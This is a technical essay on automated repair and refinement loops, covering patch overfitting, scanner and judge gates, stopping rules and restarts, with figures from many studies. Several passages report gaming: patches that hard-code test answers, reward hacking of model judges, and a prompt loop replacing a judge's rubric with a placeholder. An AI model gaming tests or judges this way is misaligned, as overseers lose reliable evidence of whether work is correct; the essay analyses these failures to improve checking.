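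Researchers call a patch overfitted if it passes the tests used to build it but fails on other required behaviour. *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) measured overfitting in patches for 778 buggy versions of six small student programs. Tests written by the course instructor guided the repair, and an independently generated suite was held out until the patches were finished. The median patch from the repair tool GenProg passed 75 per cent of the held-out tests.

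A similar tool, TrpAutoRepair, tended to break more held-out tests than it fixed when the program already passed most of its tests, as the break-even condition predicts. The students' fixes also overfitted, and neither tool did significantly better than the students.

### Language models and hidden tests

Language models also write patches that overfit to the tests, even though they can read the bug report and GenProg could not. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) covers 449 reported issues from real Python projects. One system wrote a patch for each issue and another wrote a test from the issue's description. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 patches passed the generated test straight away, but 50 of them (21.8 per cent) failed the projects' own tests, which neither system could see.

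The other 220 patches went into a loop that revised the patch, or occasionally the test, for up to 15 rounds. This produced 22 new passes, of which 14 failed the hidden tests. Of the eight that passed, one had already been correct before the loop. The loop also broke two other patches that had been correct, so the net gain was five correct patches.

Among all accepted patches, the share that failed the hidden tests rose from 21.8 to 25.5 per cent with Claude and from 33.0 to 35.9 per cent with GPT-4o. Part of the rise is probably due to harder issues, because only patches that had failed the generated test entered the loop.

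In one issue, the admin pages of Django, a web framework, displayed stored JSON data with Python's single quotation marks instead of JSON's double ones. The generated test checked one small example. The refined patch converted that example correctly, but it displayed the marker for an empty field in place of data it could not convert. The hidden test required the page to show the original data in that case.

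Other measurements point the same way, although they count different things:

- *SWE-agent and Agentless.* *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents Through the Lens of Traceability* (2025) counted patches that passed the agent's own test for the bug but failed the project's tests. They made up 17 to 26 per cent of patched tasks for SWE-agent, which chooses its own steps, and 4 to 5 per cent for Agentless, which follows a fixed sequence.
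- *Linux kernel crashes.* *Rethinking Kernel Program Repair* (2025) reports a manual check of 31 GPT-4o patches that had stopped a crash. It found 14 of them wrong and only 10 plausibly correct.
- *Faulty repairs in general.* In *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026), 16.4 per cent of the faulty repairs had passed all the developers' tests.
- *Stronger tests on a standard benchmark.* *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a method that writes extra tests for the SWE-bench coding benchmark, partly by inventing wrong patches that the old tests accept. According to a later audit by Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, the new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed, or about 20 per cent.

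Some of those 2,184 may be sound, because stronger tests can also be wrong. Before its main evaluation, SWE-ABS revised or removed new tests for 53 of 500 tasks because they depended on details of the reference solution.

An overfitted security patch may block only the attack used to test it, for example by recognising that attack's input or disabling the feature. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) argues that such a patch is worse than none, because it hides a flaw that is still there.

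### Safeguards that a scanner does not check

A program can also lose a safeguard and still pass both its tests and a security scan. *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 24 short Python and Java programs for jobs such as logging users in and querying databases. Each program was revised for ten rounds under each of four kinds of request, making 96 chains of revisions per model: add features, improve performance, improve security, or a vaguely worded request. Most of these requests ask for changes rather than repairs, but the problem of judging the result is the same.

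With GPT-4o and no safeguards, 42 of the 96 chains (43.7 per cent) had more vulnerabilities after ten rounds than at the start, according to Semgrep, a scanner that looks for known dangerous patterns. The share was 52.8 per cent for feature requests and 28.6 per cent even for security requests. These two percentages are approximate, because neither gives a whole number of chains out of 24. Chen and colleagues counted only serious vulnerabilities and found increases in 4.2 to 10.5 per cent of chains for three other models.

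The obvious remedy is to reject any version in which the scanner finds something new. Chen and colleagues tried this and several alternatives with GPT-5-Nano. Claude Opus 4.5 then reviewed the code for latent security problems, meaning weaknesses such as a missing input check that match no scanner rule. Its verdicts never influenced the loop. The paper gives percentages without stating how many chains lie behind this comparison, but all of them match whole numbers out of 96:

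| Protection | Chains with more serious vulnerabilities (scanner) | Chains with more latent problems (reviewer) | Lines changed in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 (11.5%) | 12 (12.5%) | 71,998 |
| Security advice in the prompt | 9 (9.4%) | 10 (10.4%) | 54,263 |
| Tests must pass | 10 (10.4%) | 22 (22.9%) | 40,977 |
| Scanner must find nothing new | 0 | 20 (20.8%) | 71,348 |
| Both tests and scanner | 0 | 12 (12.5%) | 39,590 |
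| SCAFFOLD-CEGIS | 0 | 2 (2.1%) | 58,216 |

The scanner gate reduced measured degradation to zero, but the reviewer found more hidden problems in 20 chains, compared with 12 without any protection. Chen and colleagues conclude that the gate made hidden degradation worse. They suggest that the model treated a clean scan as proof of safety and attempted larger changes.

I don't think the data support this. If the gate had no effect, a difference at least this large would still arise about one time in six. The true uncertainty may be greater, because the 96 chains share only 24 programs. The runs with the scanner gate also changed slightly fewer lines than the unprotected runs, so there is no sign that the gate led to larger changes. Each gate on its own had 20 or more, but combining them brought the number back to 12, which is hard to explain except by chance. The experiment does show that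 a fifth of the chains can have hidden damage despite a perfect scanner record.

In one case that the researchers confirmed by hand, the model was asked to simplify a program and deleted the function that validated user input. Neither Semgrep nor a second scanner reported anything because the database queries were still written in a safe form, but user input now reached the queries without a separate check.

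The SCAFFOLD-CEGIS gate accepts a new version only if it meets four conditions:

1. It passes all the tests.
2. The scanner finds no increase in serious vulnerabilities or in risk relative to the program's length.
3. The numbers of lines added and deleted stay within a limit.
4. The important safeguards, which the paper calls anchors, are still in place.

The system finds anchors by looking for validation functions, permission checks and any code that screens user input before it reaches a sensitive operation. If a version fails the gate, the system records the reason and lets the model try again. When the retries run out, it rolls back to the last accepted version and moves on to the next request.

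With this gate, the reviewer found more latent problems in only 2 of 96 chains, compared with 12 without it. If the gate had no effect, a difference this large would occur in only about one in a hundred comparisons. But the system completed only 77 per cent of the requests with the gate and rolled back the rest. Without the record of past failures, it completed only 66 per cent. These rates seem to come from a smaller run, because no whole number out of 960 requests gives the published 77.14 per cent.

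Some of the improvement may come from rejecting changes, since an unchanged program can't get worse. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because combining the tests with the scanner changed fewer lines and still left 12 chains worse. The anchors are the obvious other explanation, but the paper doesn't report the reviewer's findings for versions of the system without them.

The reviewer is also noisy. In a related test with GPT-5-Nano, the reviewer found more reliability problems in 42.5 per cent of chains, even though the average number of such problems fell slightly. Many chains can therefore show more problems when the code is not getting worse overall.

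### Model judges and human readers

When the checker is a model that grades prose, the score can rise while human readers see no improvement. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means raising a score by exploiting its flaws. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) showed that it can happen within a single conversation, without any training. The researchers had the same model grade and rewrite each of 23 human-written college application essays for five rounds. They varied how many earlier rounds the model could see in each role, which gave 92 chains of rewrites per model. Three human annotators graded each essay with the same rubric, without knowing which round it came from.

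With GPT-3.5, the judge and the annotators gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose and levelled off, while the annotators' scores fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. With GPT-4, the judge still scored the essays too high, but the annotators' scores recovered in the later rounds.

The gap was clear when the judge and the writer had the same number of earlier rounds in context, and statistically insignificant when the numbers differed. When a copy of the judge graded the essays one at a time, with no history, its scores stayed close to the human scores. The model could evidently grade these essays reasonably well, but sharing the writer's context distorted its grades.

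Later work suggests that a fresh context is not always enough. Yamaguchi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) to Explore Better Explanations*, had Claude Sonnet 4 write advice for rice farmers from an analysis of yield data and refine it for ten rounds. Twelve crop scientists and 14 language models then scored every version:

| Average score | Original | Best version | Round 10 |
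|---|---|---|---|
| Crop scientists | 3.68 | 4.91 (round 3) | 2.64 |
| Language models | 4.78 | 6.21 (round 4) | 5.18 |

The scientists thought the final version was clearly worse than the original, but the models rated it higher. None of these judges had guided the revisions, so the loop had not adapted to them. One problem was that later versions discussed costs in more detail without any cost data. The models still ranked the rounds in much the same order as the scientists, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.90, and put the best version only one round later than the scientists did. Their rankings were more useful than their scores, but all of these results come from a single chain of revisions.

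Loops that rewrite prompts have the same weakness. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), a practitioner's report on such loops in contract review and code assessment, describes one that replaced a judge's entire scoring rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies no longer contained ratings, so the software filled in a default of 3 out of 5. That default was closer to the reference scores than the judge's real ratings had been, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the loop kept the placeholder. In another case, a prompt that adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary raised the pass rate for explanations from 23 to 80 per cent, with no change in how precisely the system identified defects.

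### Held-out checks

A held-out check is one that the loop never uses. For the leap-year function, testing 2028 after the loop had finished would expose the stored answers. If the loop received that failure as a finding, the repairer could add a fourth answer to the list, and the check would no longer be independent.

A test's results need to be hidden from the pipeline as well as its content. Wu and colleagues classify a test as held out only if both stay hidden until the pipeline has chosen its final version. Ahmed and colleagues' experiment supports this definition. When they hid the generated test and told Claude only whether the patch had passed, 8 of 14 newly passing patches still failed the project's tests, compared with 14 of 22 when Claude could read the test.

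Even a good check becomes less reliable with repeated use. Suppose a held-out test suite passes one faulty version in five. If the pipeline sends each failure back and tries up to five faulty versions, and their chances of passing are independent, the probability that one passes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent.

It also matters who writes the tests, because a model that misreads a requirement may write the same misreading into both the program and its tests. Smith and colleagues found that patches built with the instructor's tests did much better on the generated tests than patches built with the generated tests did on the instructor's. Held-out checks should also cover new cases of requirements the repairer was given, because it cannot be expected to meet requirements it never received. Wu and colleagues cite an inspection of 300 benchmark tasks in which 10 per cent of the descriptions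 lacked necessary information, such as an exact name that the tests required.

Wahi's system warns of overfitting whenever the pass rate rises on the cases that guide the loop but not on the held-out ones. This is sensible, but it will produce false alarms with small suites. Some of Wahi's suites have fewer than 20 cases, and rerunning an unchanged suite could change the result by one case.

Extra checks can also reject good repairs. Wu and colleagues describe a comparison in which ten repair tools ranked a correct patch first in 176 cases. A filter meant to remove overfitted patches reduced that number to 127, while a different filter raised it to 185. The loss is therefore avoidable, but a pipeline has to measure how many good versions a check rejects as well as how many faulty ones it catches.

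### A different final judge

Changing the judge for the final check helps if the new judge doesn't share the first one's errors. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, a fresh copy of the same model was enough, but even a different model may share the errors. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) describes models trained on their own verdicts on their answers. This training raised the score the judge gave by 0.14 without improving accuracy, and the effect also appeared when independent judges rescored the answers. Training changes a model far more than a few rounds of revision do, so this is only indirect evidence about repair loops.

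The same study offers a way to estimate the danger before running the loop, by multiplying the share of answers that are wrong by the share of those wrong answers that the judge accepts. On one set of programming problems, about 70 per cent of the answers were wrong and the judge accepted 44.5 per cent of those, which gives 0.31. This measure ranked the settings correctly by severity. It also explains why a Llama model that accepted only 13 per cent of its own wrong answers showed less inflation than a Qwen model that accepted 65 per cent. Calculating it requires a sample with known answers.

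### Comparison with the original

Comparing the result with round 0 can reveal damage that no test covers. The original leap-year function and its repaired version give different answers for 49 of the 200 years from 1901 to 2100, but a correct repair would change only the answer for 2100. The comparison shows that a small repair has changed far too much, even if nobody knows the right answer for any year. The anchors in SCAFFOLD-CEGIS work similarly by protecting safeguards that the program already has.

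The original is an imperfect standard because the loop started with faulty content. Wu and colleagues describe a repair tool that added generated tests to protect existing behaviour. With these tests, its patches broke less of that behaviour in 16 of 19 relevant cases. But tests that copy a buggy program's behaviour can preserve the bug. The tool's fixes became more complete in two cases and less complete in two others.

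Many differences are also hard to judge. In another study the audit covers, researchers compared 877 accepted patches with the developers' fixes and found suspicious differences in 260. They inspected 77 of these by hand and classed 22 patches as incorrect, 4 as correct and 51 as uncertain. A live pipeline has no developer's fix to compare with, so it may face even more cases that only someone who knows the software's purpose can settle.

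A comparison between two versions of a piece of prose is only as reliable as the reader making it. The language models that scored the rice advice could assess both the original and the final version, and they still rated higher the one that the crop scientists thought was worse. Comparing specific facts is safer than asking which version is better overall. For the bridge summary, this would mean checking each date, figure and instruction against the original draft, including details that no rule had listed.

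## When should a loop stop, and when should it start again from scratch?

After a loop has finished, comparing the final version with the original can reveal damage. A good stopping rule ends the loop before damage becomes likely. Another round may fix a faulty version or spoil a sound one, and it costs money either way.

### The decision rule

Let b be the probability that the current version is sound, v the extra value of a sound version over a faulty one, and k the cost of a round. With correction rate c and corruption rate γ, another round is worth running if

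(1 − b) · c · v > b · γ · v + k

The left side is the expected value of corrections. The right side is the expected loss from corruptions plus the cost of the round. Suppose c is 30 per cent, γ is 5 per cent, a sound version is worth $10 more than a faulty one, and a round costs $0.20:

| Probability that the draft is sound | Value of corrections | Loss from corruptions | Cost of the round | Net |
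|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $1.20 | $0.30 | $0.20 | +$0.70 |
| 95% | $0.15 | $0.475 | $0.20 | −$0.525 |

With these figures, the break-even point is an 80 per cent chance that the draft is sound. If running a round carried no penalty, it would be c ÷ (c + γ), or 86 per cent.

The probability that a draft is sound should take into account the checker's verdict on that draft. Suppose the checker accepts 20 per cent of faulty drafts and rejects 10 per cent of sound ones. If 60 per cent of all drafts are sound, a draft that passes has an 87 per cent chance of being sound, and one that fails has a 16 per cent chance. The loop should therefore stop after a pass and repair after a failure.

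If 95 per cent of all drafts are sound, a rejected draft is still 70 per cent likely to be sound. Another round is then worth about $0.34 if the corruption rate γ, the share of sound drafts that a repair spoils, is 5 per cent. It loses about $0.16 if γ is 12 per cent, the rate at which GPT-5.5 spoiled Claude's working programs. Anyone running a pipeline with good first drafts therefore needs to know its corruption rate before acting on a rejection.

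The rule accounts only for the next round, so it can stop the loop too early when a repair has to make things worse first, for example when changing a function's arguments breaks its callers.

### VRR-Stop: estimating whether another round will help

In *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, Wu and colleagues turned a version of this rule into a method called VRR-Stop. It uses four error rates: the checker's false acceptance and false rejection rates, and the repairer's c and γ. In their experiments, they treated rounds as free. The loop works as follows:

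1. Ask the checker for eight separate verdicts on the current version.
2. Update the odds that the version is valid. Each acceptance multiplies them by (1 − false rejection rate) ÷ false acceptance rate. Each rejection multiplies them by false rejection rate ÷ (1 − false acceptance rate).
3. Convert the odds to a probability b and calculate the expected gain from another round, (1 − b)c − bγ.
4. Repair if the gain is positive and stop otherwise. After five repairs, stop regardless.

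Only the sign of the gain matters, so rough estimates of the rates can be enough. Wu and colleagues estimate the checker's two rates without labels, by sorting versions into those it accepts often and those it accepts rarely. They estimate c and γ from up to 300 pairs of versions, before and after repair, whose validity is known.

The main test used the mismatched prompt on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. There, c was 32 per cent and γ 79 per cent, so the loop should stop once b reaches 29 per cent. The false acceptance rate was 36 per cent, the false rejection rate was 18 per cent, and about 70 per cent of first answers were valid. If b is calculated from the true rates, an answer accepted in five of eight checks has about a 75 per cent chance of being valid, and the loop stops. An answer accepted in four has a 27 per cent chance, and the loop repairs it. Under favourable conditions,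 where c was 42 per cent and γ only 2 per cent, the threshold was 95 per cent, so an answer with a 75 per cent chance of being valid would get another round.

This calculation treats the eight verdicts as independent. If a model misreads the problem the same way every time, eight verdicts are little more reliable than one.

The table gives the share of valid final answers in four of the settings:

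| Setting (figures in per cent) | No repair | Five fixed rounds | VRR-Stop | VRR-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B, favourable | 74.0 | 87.5 | 84.5 | 81.0 |
| Qwen 3B, mismatched prompt | 70.0 | 11.6 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
| Mistral 7B, mismatched prompt | 50.7 | 4.7 | 46.3 | 48.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, mismatched prompt | 80.3 | 5.7 | 22.3 | 79.3 |

In the headline result, shown in the second row, VRR-Stop beat five fixed rounds by 60.6 percentage points while using 0.72 rounds on average. Five fixed rounds are a very weak baseline here, because the researchers had changed numbers or conditions in the repairer's copy of each problem. VRR-Stop beat no repair at all by 2.2 points, which could be chance. The average of 0.72 rounds also excludes the checking, which takes about 14 checker calls per problem at eight verdicts per version.

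A simpler rule, which stopped as soon as most verdicts were acceptances, gave 69.0 per cent. VRR-Stop also beat a version that used the true rates (69.4 per cent), which should not happen if its model is accurate. The estimated false acceptance rate was too low, so VRR-Stop gave acceptances too much weight and stopped sooner. That probably helped because most repairs in this setting did damage.

VRR-Stop kept repairing good answers because the Llama checker's verdicts were close to chance. Increasing the number of samples from 120 to 300 did not help, as the estimated false rejection rate fell from 27 per cent to 8 per cent, further from the true rate of 61 per cent.

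VRR-Guard is the fallback for such cases. It keeps the best version so far and replaces it only if a new version gets at least five more acceptances out of eight. A version with four acceptances can never be replaced, since a new version would need nine. This explains why VRR-Guard's results stay close to those of no repair, ranging from 2 points below to 7 points above across seven settings. The researchers chose the margin of five after trying every margin from zero to eight on the same settings, so results may be worse on a new task. VRR-Guard also has to generate and check later versions before rejecting them, so when the checker is as poor as Llama was here, skipping repair gives the same quality with less computation.

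### Simpler stopping rules

Most loops use rules that need no error rates. Each works in some cases and fails in others:

| Stop when | Advantage | Failure case |
|---|---|---|
| The loop reaches a fixed cap | Always ends the loop | The first repair spoils a sound draft, or the cap cuts off a proof one round too early |
| No violations are left | Needs only the ordinary check | The repaired leap-year function, which stores the answers to its three tests |
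| Recent edits are small | Needs no judge of quality | A program that changes by one line a round and fails the same test each time |
| The score has not risen for several rounds | Tolerates one bad round | A slow search that finds its next improvement after six rejected revisions |
| A version repeats an earlier one | Catches cycles of any length | Two alternating versions whose punctuation differs slightly each time |
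| Many checks change status at once | Can catch a destructive rewrite | Adding a missing import, which makes 40 failing tests pass |

In code, small edits are an especially misleading sign that a loop has finished. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, found that when small coding models had just seen their failed program, they returned a nearly identical one in 33 to 68 per cent of retries. A rule that stops a loop when the edits become small would rightly end these loops, but the pipeline should treat the result as stuck rather than finished.

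A pipeline can detect repeats with little computation by storing a hash of each version. A hash is a short code that is always the same for the same text. In the bridge summary, the hash after round 2 would match the hash of the first draft. Because a single extra space changes the hash, the pipeline should standardise spacing before hashing. If the repairer samples at random or is given its history, a match doesn't prove that the loop is in a cycle, but it is a good reason to change the prompt or start again.

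When the number of checks that change status jumps, the pipeline should count new passes and new failures separately. The total is Agyekum and Santos's best predictor of regressions, but it also rises when a repair goes unusually well. If most of the changes are new failures, the pipeline can roll back just that repair and try another.

A variant of the small-edits rule measures changes in meaning. In *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, a program converts each draft into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the loop stops after two consecutive revisions each change these numbers by less than a set threshold. On 60 questions that require combining facts from several passages, this used 38 per cent fewer tokens than always running six rounds, with nearly the same quality. However, returning the first draft used 86 per cent fewer tokens and scored slightly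 higher (0.70 against 0.67 out of 1), so six rounds were too many for this task.

A fuller version also had a model score every draft and stopped when the score did not rise. The scoring made it more than twice as expensive as running all six rounds. Picking each question's highest-scoring draft in hindsight would have raised the average to 0.785, though some of that gain comes from drafts that a noisy judge overrated by chance.

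*CyberCorrect* (Wu, Liu and Shu, 2026) combines several rules. After each revision, the system uses the agreement among five new solutions, the model's stated confidence and a check of each reasoning step to estimate how serious the remaining errors are. It stops after at most three rounds, or earlier if this estimate changes by less than 0.05 or the answer matches the one from two rounds before. It rolls back if the estimate rises by more than 0.1.

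With GPT-4 on 440 reasoning tasks, CyberCorrect reached 79.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 73.6 for the best rival method and 58.4 without correction. The researchers built this test themselves and planted an error in 360 of the tasks, which favours a system designed to find errors. On two public tests, its lead over the same rival was 3.2 points. Better stopping explains only part of the gain. Removing the component that decides when to stop lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, while removing the error detector lowered it by 7.4. The first stopping condition can also be met while the answer is still wrong, because the estimate can stay constant at a high level.

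### When a new attempt is the better bet

To start from scratch, a loop discards the current attempt and its history and generates a new attempt from the original task. In *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, Jain and Vedam (2026) state that a loop should restart only if a new attempt is more likely to succeed within the remaining budget than the current one. Knowing that the current attempt will probably fail is not enough, because a new one may fail too.

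Suppose half of all attempts would fail, and a monitor correctly predicts 90 per cent of successes and 90 per cent of failures. If the pipeline restarts whenever the monitor predicts failure, it abandons some attempts that would have succeeded, and these make up 5 per cent of all attempts. If new attempts never succeed in the time left, the restarts lower the success rate by 5 percentage points. If 80 per cent of new attempts succeed, the restarts raise it by 35 percentage points. Jain and Vedam give the same range to show that a monitor's accuracy does not determine whether acting on its predictions helps.

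The best time to restart depends on how many rounds successful attempts take. If attempts succeed within three rounds or not at all, the loop should restart after the third failure. But if a job always takes ten rounds, restarting after the third discards three rounds of progress. Three failed checks look the same in both cases, so the pipeline needs data from earlier runs or some measure of partial progress to tell which case applies.

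Data on whether restarting works better than continuing can be hard to get. Jain and Vedam collected 194 agent runs on 19 software issues and compared the two options at several points. None of the 103 comparisons was conclusive by their standard. At one point, restarting appeared to help one model by 2.3 percentage points, but that gain came entirely from a single failed attempt. Restarting at the same point lowered a second model's result by 42.3 points.

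### The Debugging Decay Index and fresh starts

Adnan and Kuhn proposed timing fresh starts by how quickly repair loses its effect. Their Debugging Decay Index fits the curve

E(t) = E₀ · e^(−λt)

Here E(t) is the share of still-unsolved problems that attempt t solves, E₀ is the share that the first draft solves, and λ is the rate of decay. The number of attempts before effectiveness has fallen by θ per cent is

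t(θ) = ln(100 ÷ (100 − θ)) ÷ λ, rounded up

For Qwen2.5-Coder, λ was 0.4624, so a fall of 80 per cent takes 1.609 ÷ 0.4624 = 3.48 attempts, which rounds up to four. The curve fits this model well. From an E₀ of 76.2 per cent, it predicts that six attempts will solve 94.3 per cent of the problems, and the measured figure was 94.2 per cent.

The index shows how much less effective repair has become, but not whether a new draft would do better. The remaining problems may be just as hard to solve in a new draft.

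Adnan and Kuhn therefore tested fresh starts directly. Nine models had six attempts at each HumanEval problem, either as one continuous loop or with a fresh start once effectiveness was due to have fallen by 50 or 80 per cent. The table shows the three largest gains and the two models that got worse in one condition:

| Model (problems solved, per cent) | Continuous repair | Fresh start at 50% | Fresh start at 80% |
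|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.6 | 82.3 | 81.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 84.1 | 92.1 | 90.2 |
| Mistral Instruct | 54.3 | 62.8 | 57.3 |
| Codestral 22B | 89.0 | 88.4 | 91.5 |
| Devstral 24B | 94.5 | 93.9 | 95.1 |

Fresh starts did better in 16 of the 18 comparisons and lost the other two by one problem each. Several of the gains were almost as small, and Arimbur's repeated runs of the same first prompt differed by five problems, so only the larger gains are good evidence that fresh starts work better.

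The experiment supports fresh starts for these mostly small models, but gives little support to the formula for timing them. The earlier restart was better for six of the nine models. For Llama and DeepSeek, it came after a single repair attempt, which is close to generating a new program each time. Adnan and Kuhn did not compare their calculated restart times with restarting every model at the same arbitrary round.

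### Repair against new samples

A loop that restarts after every failure becomes resampling, where the model writes new programs until one passes. A fair test compares repair with resampling on the same budget, because any second attempt raises the chance of success.

Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, compared repairing programs with writing new ones, using GPT-4 on a set of harder programming problems. When GPT-4 wrote ten drafts and repaired each failing draft once, its pass rate was 1.05 times that of 20 new programs. When it wrote two drafts and made ten repairs of each, the pass rate was 0.97 times that of 22 new programs. Having more varied first drafts helped more than making more repairs of each, probably because one draft was then more likely to be close to correct. The quality of the feedback also limited repair. In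 a small test where people explained the bugs instead of GPT-4, the share of successful repairs rose from 33.3 to 52.6 per cent.

Whether repair works better than drawing new samples depends on the task. *Dr. Boot* (2025) reports that repair rarely beat sampling twice as many programs on MBPP, but came close and sometimes did better on the harder problems that Olausson and colleagues used. A pipeline can also generate new samples all at once, whereas each repair has to wait for the previous check.

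Verma separated the effect of the feedback from that of seeing the failed program. Three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder had up to eight retries on 378 short Python tasks, all at the same temperature. The table gives the share solved:

| What the retry prompt added to the task | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| The failed program and a notice that it was wrong | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
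| The failed program and the test results | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| The same, with an instruction to diagnose the fault first | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

Showing the models test results made no clear difference compared with only telling them that their attempt had failed. The two smaller models did worse when they saw the failed program, which they tended to copy. Solved programs from other tasks did not cause this harm, so the longer prompt was not the cause. Across six configurations from two model families, the harm shrank as first attempts got better. At 7 billion parameters, the differences could be due to chance.

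Arimbur found a similar trend in somewhat larger models. With the smallest, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, resampling five programs from scratch scored 79.9 per cent on HumanEval, compared with 76.8 per cent for a first draft plus four repairs. Repair scored 2.4 and 3.6 points higher than resampling with two larger Llama models, and the two methods tied with Qwen3 32B. Repair used a temperature of 0 and resampling used 0.8, so the feedback may not explain the whole difference.

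Arimbur also concludes that repair uses fewer tokens than resampling, citing 112,000 against 231,000 for Llama 3.3 70B. The comparison is unfair because the resampling figure includes five programs for every problem, even when the first one passed. Resampling used about 280 tokens per program, while the repair loop used about 475 on each of its 236 attempts. If resampling had stopped at the first passing program and needed a similar number of attempts, it would have used about 66,000 tokens. In Verma's test, where both methods stopped at the first pass, resampling used the fewest tokens at every size.

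For short programs and small models, writing a few new drafts is a better default than repairing the old one. For stronger models, the choice depends on whether the failure contains useful information. For example, a missing name is easy to repair, but it may be easier to replace a wrong algorithm than to fix it.

### Restarting agents on long tasks

An agent working on a large codebase may use thousands of tokens to find the right files before it edits anything. If it starts again from scratch, it has to repeat that search.

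Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, used 147,002 recorded runs on software issues to estimate the effect of restarting. They simulated stopping a run after 20,000 tokens and replacing it with another recorded run on the same issue, with a limit of 75,000 tokens for the two runs together. A monitor selected the least promising half of the runs for replacement. Restarting lowered the share of solved issues in all four combinations of model and agent framework, from 46.2 to 41.5 per cent in one and from 28.7 to 20.7 per cent in another. Letting every run continue solved more issues at lower cost in 216 of the 224 cases they tried across different budgets and thresholds.

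The monitors could partly distinguish easy issues from hard ones. At 20,000 tokens, however, they were no better than chance at telling an attempt that would succeed from one that would fail on the same issue. They therefore couldn't identify which attempts to abandon, and each restart left only 55,000 tokens for the new attempt.

A restart can work better when it keeps some of the earlier work. Srinivasan and colleagues describe another system, FailFast–RestartSmart, that lets the new attempt use edits saved from the old one. With one model, this raised the share of solved issues from 66.6 to 71.8 per cent, while a restart without the edits reached 66.8 per cent.

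Saved work can also hinder the next attempt. Graviet and Shah (2026), in *Returning to Development States*, gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a million tokens for each of 25 runs on five terminal tasks. Up to three independent attempts solved the task in 17 runs. One attempt followed by up to two new agents, each starting from a saved copy of the first agent's machine, solved it in 6. The new agents inherited wrong partial solutions and kept editing them. They also had to work out what the first agent had been doing. In one case this took about 190,000 tokens, while a fresh attempt succeeded with about 90,000.

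The result reversed on a task where the progress was stored in a database outside the code. Restoring the whole machine succeeded in four of five runs, while starting clean or with only the saved code changes failed every time. This was a single task that the researchers designed to need the database. Graviet also works for Daytona, the company whose snapshot software they used.

These results seem to disagree about whether to keep going because they concern different moments. Srinivasan and colleagues interrupted agents that were still working and had their own history in context. Graviet and Shah mostly compared ways to proceed after an attempt had failed, when a new agent had to take over without that history. A reasonable policy is to let an active agent use its budget unless there is specific evidence that it is stuck, and to start clean after a failure unless the saved state contains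 progress that would be hard to rebuild.

### Setting a cap from logs

A team can choose its own cap on rounds by running the loop for longer than it plans to in production and measuring what each round adds.

1. Take a few hundred typical items and run up to eight rounds on each, saving every version, verdict and cost. On some items, continue after a pass to see what later rounds would spoil.
2. Grade the saved versions with held-out tests or human review.
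3. Replay each candidate stopping rule on the same saved versions. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* used this method so that differences between rules could not come from different drafts.
4. For each round, count the items that the rule would have repaired, and how many of them became sound or stopped being sound.
5. Convert the counts to money and choose the cap with the highest running total.

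Here is an invented example with 400 items, using the earlier values of $10 for a sound item and $0.20 for a round:

| Round | Items repaired | Corrected | Spoiled | Net value | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | 52 | 6 | +$428.00 | $428.00 |
| 2 | 105 | 14 | 5 | +$69.00 | $497.00 |
| 3 | 88 | 5 | 4 | −$7.60 | $489.40 |
| 4 | 80 | 4 | 2 | +$4.00 | $493.40 |
| 5 | 75 | 1 | 3 | −$35.00 | $458.40 |

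The best cap is two, because the small gain in round 4 doesn't make up for the loss in round 3. In other logs a later gain might, so the running total matters more than the first negative round. The counts are uncertain, however. The standard error of corrections minus corruptions is roughly the square root of their sum, which in round 3 is three items, or $30. Caps of two, three and four are therefore indistinguishable here, and two is the cheapest. The team should confirm the choice on items it did not use to make it, and set separate caps for kinds of work that behave differently.

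The team can use the same sample to decide whether to restart. Of the items that still fail after round 2, it can continue repairing a random half and restart the other half from scratch with the same remaining budget. If more of the restarted items end up sound, the loop should restart after round 2. The team needs to measure both the cap and the restart point again whenever the model, the prompt or the checker changes.

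## What should a pipeline do when repair fails?

Whatever cap a team sets on repair attempts, some items will reach it with violations left. How the pipeline should handle them depends on why the repairs failed. The content may have a fault that the repairer can't fix, the checker may be wrong, or two requirements may conflict.

### Finding the cause

Checker errors are more common among items that reach the cap than among items that fail the first check. Suppose 200 of 1,000 drafts are faulty and the checker rejects them all. Because one rule is mistaken, it also rejects 24 of the 800 sound drafts, so 11 per cent of the rejected drafts are sound. If the loop repairs 90 per cent of the faulty drafts but can never satisfy the mistaken rule, 44 items reach the cap, and 24 of them (55 per cent) were originally sound. The repairs may have damaged those 24, so the pipeline should keep the originals.

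Three inexpensive tests help to find the cause:

- Run the check again on the same text. If the verdict changes, the checker is unreliable. If it stays the same, the checker may still be consistently wrong, as in the example.
- Use a second checker of a different kind. If the two disagree, one of them is wrong, and a person can look at a few such cases for each rule.
- Look for requirements that alternate, as length and access on foot do in the bridge summary. The repairer should then get both in one report. If that fails too, they may be incompatible, and someone may have to relax one of them.

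If the same violation survives every round and both checkers confirm it, the repairer probably can't fix it.

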